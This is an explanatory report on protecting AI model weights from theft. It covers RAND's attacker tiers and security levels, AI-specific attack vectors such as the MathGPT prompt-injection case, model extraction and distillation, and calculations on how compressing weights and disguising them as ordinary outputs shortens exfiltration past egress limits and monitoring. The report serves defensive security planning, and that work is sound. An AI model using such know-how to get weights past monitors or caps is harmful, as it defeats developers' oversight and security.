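# Attack Surfaces Specific to AI Model Weights and Their Effect on Attacker Tiers

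## Model weights and the attacker tiers used to protect them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they encode its capabilities. A large language model consists of very large tables of these numbers and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. The tables for a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, fill terabytes of storage. Many developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to their outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

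Security planners usually decide how much protection something needs by asking who might try to take it. They sort attackers into tiers by skill, money, time and infrastructure, and build defences against a chosen tier. The tiers most used for AI come from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Militaries and product testers had their own tiers long before that, for very different things.

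### Where copies exist, and what a thief needs

RAND lists five environments in which weights need protection. The first is training, which produces the initial copies. The second is research on the trained model, such as fine-tuning (training it further on a smaller set of data). The third is internal use by the company's staff. The fourth is the API, through which customers' software sends queries and receives answers. The developer loads the weights onto inference servers to answer those queries. The fifth is the premises of customers who run the model themselves, where a separate organisation manages the machines.

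Model weights are rarely kept as a single copy in one secure place. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights are mostly stored in data centres but sometimes also on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Thiergart expected companies to scale back that practice. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who work on the strongest level of protection.

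Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of the training, data and research that produced them. RAND cites reported costs, for training alone, of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure it has before training begins. RAND put the cost of running a model at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. Keeping the architecture secret adds little protection, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees have to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

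*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), compares stealing weights with stealing know-how. A stolen training method helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can also train the model further, and Thiergart pointed out that this includes removing the safety training. Guarding a copy of the weights achieves nothing if the developer has published them.

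### Attacker tiers before frontier AI

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the US Defense Department's outside advisers on the Defense Science Board, sorts attackers into six tiers. Tier I attackers exploit publicly known weaknesses using other people's code, and Tier II attackers write their own. Attackers in Tiers III and IV find new weaknesses, with those in Tier IV working in larger, organised teams. States in Tiers V and VI spend years and up to billions of dollars creating weaknesses in systems that had none. A Tier V state tampers with products during design, manufacture or delivery. A Tier VI state also uses spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

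The Board's example of the top end was Project GUNMAN, the American name for a Soviet operation. Between 1976 and 1984, the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad received sixteen IBM typewriters containing a doctored part. The typewriters transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post. The Americans learned of the operation only through a tip from another country's intelligence service. Even then, about 25 engineers working six days a week needed X-rays to find the device.

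These tiers measure the attacker's power over a system. The Board worried about stolen weapon designs, but its main concern was whether weapons and communications would keep working under attack. It drew its perimeter around the whole department, which it treated as one networked enterprise. It thought a full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible, so it proposed deterring those attackers and isolating a small part of the force from everything else (for example, 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds). An AI company cannot threaten retaliation, and it cannot easily isolate its best model when its business is answering the public's queries.

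The Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards, instead rate the attack. An evaluator looks for possible weaknesses and estimates what it would take to exploit each one. Common Criteria (2022) name five factors, each of which earns points: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. In the general scheme, according to slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, an attack that takes less than a week scores 1 point for time and one that takes more than six months scores 19, while expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of several kinds of expert. The total gives the attack potential. FMV's *Scheme Note 22*, from the Swedish certification body, lists five categories of attack potential: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. A product tested at the Basic level fails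 if a Basic attacker can break it. If only a stronger attacker could, the evaluator records a "residual vulnerability" and the product passes.

The method assumes that the asset is a product with a clear boundary and that someone secures its environment. An evaluator may set a weakness aside if the environment blocks it, for example because only authorised users can physically reach the device. That is reasonable for a card terminal, but much less so where an authorised user is the main threat. The method also allows for an attacker who obtains the product and takes it apart. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, includes access to samples among its factors. An attacker cannot buy a sample of a private model's weights, though almost anyone can pay to query the model. The method does not easily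 accommodate combined attacks either. GlobalPlatform's slides note that multi-part attacks are "not really considered", although the Common Criteria tell evaluators of combined products to check whether two weaknesses, each harmless alone, become exploitable together.

### RAND's five tiers and five levels

RAND's scale returns to classifying attackers by their resources and covers a single asset, model weights. It has five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to stop attackers in the tier of the same number. The defences in the table are examples of what RAND adds at each level, except the one for SL5, which comes from Thiergart's talk.

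| Tier | Rough size of the operation | Example of an attacker | Matching level, with an example of a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1: a log of who accesses sensitive assets |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | SL2: weights stored only on servers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal hacker group; disgruntled employee | SL3: several people must approve sensitive access |
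| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored group | SL4: hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few top-priority operations of a leading state | SL5: isolation from outside networks |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND treats the tiers as thresholds along a continuum. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, but that one could only plausibly claim this for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps "plausibly" in its own definition. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopted the five attacker tiers unchanged but renamed the security levels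 for weights WSL1 to WSL5, because they added a parallel set for know-how.

RAND calls the scale monotonic, meaning that each tier can do everything the tiers below it can. This lets planners speak of "defending up to OC3." RAND presents monotonicity as a simplification.

Insiders are hard to place on RAND's scale of attacker tiers. RAND's definition covers both people in the organisation who misuse their access and people whose access somebody else uses. A resentful researcher may have neither the hacking skills nor the budget of an OC2 attacker, yet can reach systems that an OC2 attacker cannot. RAND put insiders in OC3 because robust defence against them costs about as much as defence against a crime syndicate, although the measures only partly overlap. When its experts scored how feasible an attack was for a tier, they considered the member of the tier best at that attack. Each tier as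 a whole is therefore at least as capable as the one below it, but an individual in a higher tier may lack abilities that attackers in a lower tier have.

### Which attack surfaces are new

People who write about AI security sometimes call its attack surfaces unanticipated. There are five to consider.

- A frontier model's weights form a very large file, so a thief has to move far more data than most secrets involve.
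- Customers can query the model, and an attacker posing as a customer can learn from the answers.
- Researchers and engineers need access to the weights, or to systems that hold them, in order to do their jobs.
- Models often run in shared clouds and on accelerators (chips specialised for AI work), where the developer may not control everything around them.
- The training pipeline takes in outside software, hardware and data, and an attacker may have tampered with any of it.

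"Unanticipated" is plainly wrong for staff access and for the supply chain behind the pipeline. In 2013, the Defense Science Board placed bribed and blackmailed insiders in Tier VI and doctored products in Tier V, and GUNMAN was over by 1984. The tiers assigned to these attacks have since changed. The Board treated insiders as an instrument of the richest states, whereas RAND counts a disgruntled employee acting alone as OC3. Much of that drop comes from how RAND drew its categories and would apply equally to a bank or a chip designer, so it can't by itself show that AI has made insiders more dangerous.

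The evidence of real change is stronger for supply chains. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through software suppliers, including tampered open-source machine-learning components, as highly feasible for all five tiers. They rated hardware tampering as much harder for OC1 and OC2. These ratings concern the theft of know-how, so they apply only loosely to weights. In 2024, RAND left out data poisoning, the planting of material in training data to change how the trained model behaves, because RAND considered it unlikely to be part of a weight theft. The 2026 report includes a form of data poisoning that makes a model leak know-how.

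Product testers have long looked for side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing or power use, that reveal something about a computation. Shared hardware raises the same concern, but a developer who rents machines depends on another company for the controlled environment assumed in the Common Criteria.

The other two surfaces, size and query access, are closer to new in kind. Size is unusual because it helps the defender. Passwords, encryption keys and many design secrets are small, and so are the insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, which they describe as lacking the "size defense" that weights have. Query access is unusual because a model's correct answers are themselves valuable, and someone can train another model to imitate them (a technique called distillation) without finding any flaw in the system. A smart card also holds a secret and answers requests,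 but if it is well designed, its correct answers reveal nothing useful about the key. Neither the Board's tiers nor the Common Criteria's points system clearly accounts for an attack that uses the product as intended.

### The decisive tier

The decisive tier for an attack vector is the weakest attacker tier that could plausibly succeed against a given set of defences. An attack vector is a distinct way of getting closer to the weights, and RAND lists 38 of them. Suppose a company meets SL2 and nothing more. RAND excludes insiders from its threat model for SL2 and counts them among the biggest risks at that level, so the decisive tier for an employee who misuses legitimate access is OC3. This situation was probably common not long ago. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with some lower.

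A real theft usually strings several vectors together. If every step has to work, the chain is as hard as its hardest step, and since attackers choose their route, the system is as weak as its easiest chain. Write t(v) for the decisive tier of vector v under the defences in place. The decisive tier of the whole system is then

T = min over chains C of [ max over v in C of t(v) ].

A route with one step that needs OC2 and another that needs OC4 is open to OC4 and above. This rule relies on the scale being monotonic, so that an OC4 attacker can also manage the OC2 step. It overstates the risk when a chain has many steps that are each only barely plausible. When different kinds of attackers work together, the rule understates the risk. For example, an insider might supply the access that an outside hacker lacks, or a state might lend its tools to a criminal group, as the Defense Science Board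 warned.

A developer's target is the strongest attacker it chooses to defend against, and a company can set that target at OC4 in a published policy. The decisive tier, T, depends instead on the defences actually in place, and the company has met its target only if T lies above it. A forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly secured laptop could leave T at OC2, whatever target the policy set. The decisive tier also does not identify the likely thief. The Board observed that the most capable states use the simplest method that will work, partly to hide among ordinary attackers, so an OC5 attacker may well exploit a weakness that is open to OC2.

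T can also fall while the defences stay the same. RAND defines its tiers by people, time and money. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND report, expects AI models to make less-resourced adversaries increasingly capable. If $10,000 and a few weeks become enough for an attack that once took ten professionals, that attack moves down from OC3 to OC2. Common Criteria evaluators already account for something similar. When they assess a combined product, they can normally skip weaknesses that were public when its parts were tested, unless new technology has made one of them significantly easier to exploit.

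## What security experts judged to be new about model weights

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report that introduced the five tiers and levels, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) asked experts which attack surfaces were "unique to the protection of AI model weights" and which ones AI companies underrated. The answers helped them build a list of attack vectors and a table of scores estimating how likely each attacker tier is to succeed with each attack. The table comes close to giving a decisive tier for every vector, though only for a company with weak defences.

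### How the study worked

Eight of the team's 32 interviewees (the report's conclusion says 31) were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and six held other senior posts there. Six were information security specialists in government national security jobs, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. The list has no separate group for researchers who study attacks on models, although some of the attack vectors come from that research.

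The team also reviewed academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press coverage. It listed a vector if it found evidence of successful real-world use, if several experts testified to cases that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely. Several of the AI-specific vectors qualified under the last criterion, so the evidence for them was thinner.

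Experts gave first estimates of the scores, commented on drafts over several rounds and then argued about the scores in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not true averages. The team disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a tier could not do something its members had already done.

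### What a score means

Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in bands of 20 percentage points. Each score is for a single operation against a single target. Experts had to assume that the target was an average technology company with only widely available security, equivalent to SL1. Where an attack consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the company had it.

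An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them. A theft that takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success (a score of 4), would succeed only about 34% of the time. The score also reflects whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. This probably explains why a military takeover scores only 2 for OC5, even though RAND considers it "not too difficult" for a state.

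Repeated attempts push the other way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, which receives the lowest score, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65%. Attempts on one company are not fully independent, since all ten fail if the weakness they need does not exist. Even so, a low score is less reassuring for an attacker tier with many members than for one with few.

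RAND treats any score above 1 as feasible. If "plausibly succeed" means the same thing, the decisive tier for a vector at an SL1 company is the weakest tier that scores at least 2. Counted this way, ten of the 38 vectors are open to OC1. Another five open up at OC2, 14 at OC3, eight at OC4 and one, military takeover, only at OC5. (The report's text counts eight vectors that are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, but its printed table has nine.)

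### The five AI-specific vectors

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials and undermining the access control system account for four vectors each. Three vectors bypass the main security system, for example by finding a poorly protected copy. Three involve suppliers, and three involve data or networks that are hard to reach, for example through wiretaps. Seven need physical access, and five work through people or the organisation itself, such as through bribery and extortion. The last five are specific to AI.

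| AI-specific vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompts that trigger code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Exploiting software flaws and compromising supply chains are old methods of attack, and RAND describes their use here as AI-specific versions of broader categories. RAND suggests that these versions should be easier than the ordinary ones, because machine-learning tools change quickly and depend on a lot of unaudited outside code, and because serious flaws kept turning up in the drivers for GPUs (the most common accelerators).

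The scores hardly reflect this. Experts scored compromising the machine-learning supply chain the same at every tier as compromising ordinary code from suppliers. Their scores for flaws in machine-learning software match those for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in ordinary software, except at OC4, where the machine-learning score is one point lower. The bands may be too wide to show a difference, since a rise from 22% to 38% would leave a score unchanged. RAND also notes that these attacks may take less skill at finding flaws but more knowledge of machine learning.

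Prompts that trigger code can be used to manipulate a model into running harmful programs, if the model is able to run programs at all. RAND's example is MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code. An attacker used prompts to access the application's environment variables, which are settings that can include secret keys. This is the only AI-specific vector that scores above 1 for OC1. Extra resources add little because amateurs and intelligence agencies use the same prompt interface, and the score rises only to 4 for the strongest states.

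Even without the AI-specific category, the decisive tier for an SL1 company as a whole would probably still be OC1, the amateur tier, because nine ordinary vectors are also open to OC1. These include deceiving employees and exploiting software the company has not updated, both of which score 3. This assumes that some combination of the ordinary attacks is enough to complete a theft.

Extraction and distillation are the most novel of the five, and they have the lowest scores. Nevo and colleagues based their argument that extraction is plausible partly on an analogy with COMP128-1, an early authentication algorithm for mobile phones. Its key was meant to stay secret, yet an attacker could recover it by using the algorithm repeatedly. Current AI models were not designed to resist this kind of attack, but a frontier model has vastly more numbers to recover than a phone has in its key.

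Distillation produces a substitute for the weights without taking them. RAND listed it because the study's scope included "mimicry" of the weights alongside theft and copying. Its scores are hard to interpret because the general definition of success is progress towards stealing the weights. An expert who required a near-perfect imitation would give a much lower score than one who would accept a useful one.

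Nevo and colleagues put an asterisk beside each vector whose nature they thought could change very rapidly. All five AI-specific vectors have one. The only others that do are password guessing and social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker). The report notes that language models were already automating tailored phishing messages.

### Where the five attack surfaces appear in the list

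Query access falls squarely in the AI-specific category and the training pipeline falls partly in it, while the other three surfaces mostly appear elsewhere.

| Attack surface | Where RAND deals with it | Weakest tier scoring above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large files | An assumption about frontier models | Not scored |
| Query access | Prompts that trigger code | OC1 |
| | Distillation | OC3 |
| | Model extraction | OC4 |
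| Staff access | Bribery and extortion | OC3 |
| | Placing an agent as a job candidate | OC4 |
| Shared hardware | Side channels | OC4 |
| | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | OC2 |
| Training pipeline | Machine-learning supply chain | OC2 |
| | Poisoned training data | Not scored |

RAND assumed that weight files are large and expected them to keep growing. Side channels carry little data, so many experts thought it infeasible to leak a whole model through one. A side channel could still leak the key that decrypts the weights.

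Several categories involve staff access, since attackers can bribe or extort employees, deceive them, or find copies they left somewhere unsafe. Poorly protected copies score 2 even for OC1 and reach 5 at OC4. Bribery and extortion rise from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, the largest increase between neighbouring tiers in the table, partly because RAND counts insiders as OC3.

For shared hardware, the tier of attacker who can exploit a weakness depends on how one classifies it. Side channels have the same scores as model extraction at every tier, so they seem to require a state attacker. But RAND lists LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's memory, under machine-learning software and hardware, a vector open to OC2. The table therefore puts the two weaknesses two tiers apart, though an engineer would see both as weaknesses in the same shared chip.

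Although RAND excludes data poisoning, it lists data annotations (the labels people attach to training examples) among the things a supply-chain attacker might compromise. It also acknowledges that manipulating a model could help a thief if the company's security relies on that model's judgement, for instance to spot malicious network traffic. The case for excluding poisoning therefore weakens as a developer makes more use of AI to guard its own systems.

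### Whether security levels reveal who can attack

RAND's rule was to place each defence against an attack vector in the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 on that vector. For example, if OC3 is the weakest tier that can feasibly use an attack, the defence should first appear at SL3.

Limits on how many queries one set of credentials can make first appear at SL3, but that alone doesn't show that the experts believed OC3 attackers could copy a model through its API. The scores weakly support this inference for distillation, where OC3 gets a 2. They don't support it for extraction, where OC3 gets a 1 even though the score assumes an SL1 company, which has no such limits.

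The stated reason for the limits further weakens the inference, because it concerns recovering the weights themselves. RAND says that even at 100 tokens per second, extracting all the weights would probably take months. Under the rule, a defence against extraction should not appear until SL4, but this one appears at SL3.

Other defences give mixed results. Matching them to vectors takes some judgement, because many serve more than one purpose.

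| Defence | Closest vector | Level under the rule | Level in the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking software's reputation before using it | Compromised code from suppliers | SL2 | SL1 |
| Adding private text ahead of the user's prompt | Prompts that trigger code | SL1 | SL2 |
| Blocking queries that look like distillation | Distillation | SL3 | SL3 |
| Making small random changes to outputs | Model extraction | SL4 | SL4 |
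| Making running time independent of the weights | Side channels | SL4 | SL5 |

The mismatches arose because RAND used the scores as a starting point, then revised the benchmarks with its experts to account for how defences interact and the need for several layers in case one fails. RAND describes this as general engagement with feedback, without a strict formula. The level assigned to a defence reflects cost, convenience and caution as well as attackers' abilities, so only the scores show which attackers the experts thought capable.

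### Where the experts agreed, and what their scores leave open

Experts' opinions varied little on ordinary digital attacks, such as stolen credentials and unauthorised code, but varied a lot on physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, spying through people and side channels. Experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least settled for the two categories that matter most when asking whether a developer needs to defend against states.

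The experts mainly agreed that nobody could be confident about the AI-specific attack vectors. Their views on model extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A single row of scores doesn't show such disagreement, and a compromise score may not reflect any expert's view. A consensus was emerging, however, that insiders were a significant source of risk and that addressing this risk deserved substantial effort.

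Experts' views on defences followed a similar pattern. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about what was possible at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. They also disagreed about limits on output and how many employees should have access to the weights. They overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while a chip processes it, though it was not yet ready for production use on GPUs in mid-2024.

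RAND gives reasons to think the scores are too low. National security experts told the team that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and capable states probably have methods that outsiders have not thought of. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its domestic powers. There is little evidence to test these judgments against, since RAND knew of one leak of a leading model, arguably two, and the table contains 190 scores.

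Every score also assumes weak general security. At an SL1 company, ordinary weaknesses are so easy to exploit that the AI-specific vectors barely affect the decisive tier. At a company that has fixed its passwords, updates and stray copies, the weakest remaining route might be a query interface or machine-learning software. The table doesn't show whether this is so, because the experts did not score the same attacks again for a company at SL3 or SL4.

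The scores also reflect conditions in mid-2024. The 2026 ratings by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cover 44 vectors, but they concern know-how and do not update the 2024 scores. If Nevo is right that AI will make attackers with few resources more capable, the OC1 and OC2 columns of the 2024 table are likely to become outdated first.

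## How file size affects the theft of weights: calculations and experiments

RAND did not score file size but assumed that large files make the theft of frontier models "easier to monitor or prevent". Several groups have since tried to work out how much easier. The answer depends mostly on how far a thief can shrink the file and how much data the developer must let out of its data centre for normal operation.

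A password is a few bytes long, so an attacker who sees it for a moment can steal it. A design document might be ten megabytes, which would pass unnoticed among a company's emails. Copying terabytes of weights over a network, let alone through a side channel, takes much longer. It also produces traffic that stands out, and the defender can limit how fast any data leaves.

### What a cap on outgoing data achieves

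An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model fills 2 terabytes and a thief can use the whole of the permitted outgoing rate. The transfer time is the file size divided by the rate. If the developer has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for t days is

(1 − p)^t.

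The table below sets p at 1%.

| Permitted rate | 10-megabyte document | 2-terabyte model | Chance that the model's transfer goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | Under a tenth of a second | 4.4 hours | Over 99% |
| 10 megabits per second | 8 seconds | 18.5 days | 83% |
| 1 megabit per second | 80 seconds | 185 days | 16% |

Cutting the transfer rate a hundredfold, from one gigabit to ten megabits per second, still leaves the thief with good odds of avoiding detection. Another tenfold cut, to one megabit per second, reduces those odds far more. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the developer needs 100 days on average to notice the theft, so a cap on the rate achieves little until the transfer takes about that long. Poor monitoring can cancel the benefit of a tight cap. If the daily chance of detection were 0.1%, the 185-day transfer at one megabit per second would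 go unnoticed 83% of the time.

In RAND's attacker tiers, an 18.5-day transfer fits within the several weeks of an OC2 operation, but a 185-day transfer needs at least the several months of an OC3 operation. A cap could therefore raise the decisive tier for a network transfer by one level, even if the developer fixed no software flaws. The comparison is rough because RAND's times cover the whole operation, including the break-in, and because staying hidden for half a year also takes skill.

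A developer could also cap the total data that ever leaves its servers. In the February 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked whether all the answers a model gives in its lifetime could add up to less data than its weights. If they did, a cap just large enough for those answers would prevent even a thief in full control of the servers from sending out the complete file. The cap would work even if nobody noticed the attempted theft. Later papers credit the post with proposing such limits, though Greenblatt expected the general idea to be well known already.

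Greenblatt's example was a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 8 × 10^14 tokens. The developer could compress the text by keeping a copy of a weaker model on each side of the boundary. The weaker model predicts most of what the stronger one writes, so only the differences have to cross. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights.

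That figure was optimistic. A small experiment reported with the post got below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model. Greenblatt, who disclaimed security expertise, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to bypass physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Greenblatt expected the method to work less well for cheaper models, which produce far more text for their size.

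### How far a thief could shrink the weights

These calculations assume that the thief has to move the full file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested that assumption in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). Companies already compress models twofold or fourfold to run them more cheaply, but those versions still have to answer quickly. A thief can compress a model further, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later with more training.

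In the paper's threat model, a remote attacker has already taken over an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to disguise the weights as ordinary answers and send them to accounts the attacker controls. A partial copy is worth far less than a complete one, and the theft fails if the developer detects it before the transfer ends. The paper leaves out how the attacker got in, so its probabilities of success apply only to the last stage of a theft.

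Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models, repaired them and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice general-knowledge exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The reductions in the table assume 16 bits per original weight.

| Model | Reduction in size | MMLU score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion weights) | About 8-fold | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| | About 14-fold | 54.9 | 56.5 |
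| | About 28-fold | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion weights) | About 5-fold | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| | About 7-fold | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| | About 11-fold | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The paper's headline result, 16-fold compression with little loss, rounds up the compression figure in the second row. The repair took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what the original model needed. Randomly chosen weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file. The exam score somewhat overstates the copy's quality. The copy was markedly worse at predicting the next word in ordinary web text, where its prediction error rose from 3.28 to 3.69.

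The larger model lost much more, dropping 22 points at about 11-fold compression. At the two milder settings, it did about as well as a copy made with an existing compression method. But it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of shorter repair training.

The paper extrapolates to larger models. Brown and colleagues compressed the 70 billion weights of Llama-3-70B and found that their values stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold compression. They did not run full evaluations of the compressed model, so it is unclear how well it would have answered questions. The abstract gives a range of 16-fold to 100-fold compression, and the upper end exceeds anything they tested on an exam. The assumed target, a GPT-4-like model with 1.8 trillion weights, is 1,200 times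 larger than the model behind the headline result.

The estimate that compression could cut a theft from months to days comes from a calculation for that target, under assumptions that favour the thief. It assumes 32-fold compression, slightly more than the strongest setting tested on the exam, and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The result also depends on what the service sends its customers. With the paper's upper limits for the attacker's share of the traffic, its formula gives about 16 years to steal the uncompressed weights of a text-only service and about six months to steal the compressed ones. The estimate of months to days applies to a service that also sends each customer one image a day, where the times fall to about four months uncompressed and four days compressed.

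Compression also improves the attacker's chance of going unnoticed much more for the text-only service. At a 0.1% daily chance of detection, a four-month transfer already goes unnoticed 89% of the time, so shortening it to four days adds little. For the text-only service, compression raises the chance from well under 1% to about 83%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model keeps the chance of detection fixed however active the attacker is. The model also leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which the developer might notice.

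In the 2-terabyte example, a 16-fold reduction leaves 125 gigabytes. Transferring this at 1 megabit per second takes 11.6 days instead of 185, and with a 1% daily chance of detection, the transfer has an 89% chance of going unnoticed. It would then fit within the weeks available to OC2 instead of requiring the months available to OC3. To restore the original delay, the developer would have to lower the cap 16-fold, to about 63 kilobits per second. It is unknown whether frontier models can be compressed this much, but a developer that bases its cap on the full size of its weights is assuming that a thief will not compress them.

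### Egress limits in use

Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* reported the 16-fold result and the months-to-days estimate in 2024, so developers could already take compression into account when Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" alongside the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company described more than 100 security controls, many of them established practice at other security-conscious organisations, but said this one was more specific to model weights. Its systems could block suspicious traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult for a thief to take the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of the company's network. It also found that imposing the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its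 systems.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed egress controls first among ten notable controls. It said that they made stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, a more modest claim than the goal Anthropic set in 2025. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report, again lists egress limits among ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying them. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the February list gives a rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take or tell whether Anthropic has reached its goal.

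RAND's benchmarks call for hardware-enforced limits on output from SL4 upwards. A physical limit holds even if the theft goes undetected, whereas a software limit may fail if the attacker takes over the machine that runs it. The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues makes a physical limit the last line of defence around "Weight Enclaves", the isolated areas where machines have direct access to the weights. Under the standard, the weights must be much larger than the outputs that need to leave; otherwise, the developer needs other controls.

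To meet that condition, the draft standard suggests keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only the answer, or summarising results before they leave. It also suggests putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave with the model. These measures suit a developer that uses its model mainly for internal research, which is the standard's primary use case. They would be less useful to a company whose customers want long answers, images or video.

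The standard also makes ordinary work harder. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and any transfer above the limit must use encrypted physical media. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because the sites need to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. One speculative answer is to physically carry storage between the sites once a day to synchronise them.

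### The dispute among RAND's experts

In 2024 RAND reported a "heated debate" about limiting the output rate of systems with access to the weights. Some of its experts thought such limits an "incredibly useful prevention tool" that would barely affect legitimate use. Others thought them ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate use. Later research bears on both the limits' effectiveness and their effect on legitimate use.

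How much a cap on outgoing data would disrupt service depends on how much data customers need. Greenblatt's post cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At roughly 17 bits per token, that comes to about 280 gigabytes a day, so OpenAI's customers together received the equivalent of a 2-terabyte model about once a week. A cap just high enough to allow this traffic would not be very tight.

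Compressing the answers would allow a tighter limit on outgoing data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) shrank real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. At that ratio, OpenAI's customers would have needed ten weeks to receive 2 terabytes of compressed answers. Asking a model to rewrite its answers succinctly shrank solutions to competition maths problems to about 4% of their original size, and choosing the most compressible answers reduced accuracy only slightly.

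The paper's most extreme method sends only ten yes-or-no answers. A small model outside the boundary attempts a problem, then asks a large model ten questions about its attempt. On easier tests, this fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that only the stronger models had solved, and on harder tests it fixed 7% to 38%. Much of the gain on the easier tests came from the small model re-examining its work. On one set of school maths problems, it fixed 23% with the large model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. The large model was also given the correct solution, which it would not have in real use. Rinberg and colleagues tested only maths, science and code, where answers are easy to check, so they don't know whether the method would work for advice or creative writing.

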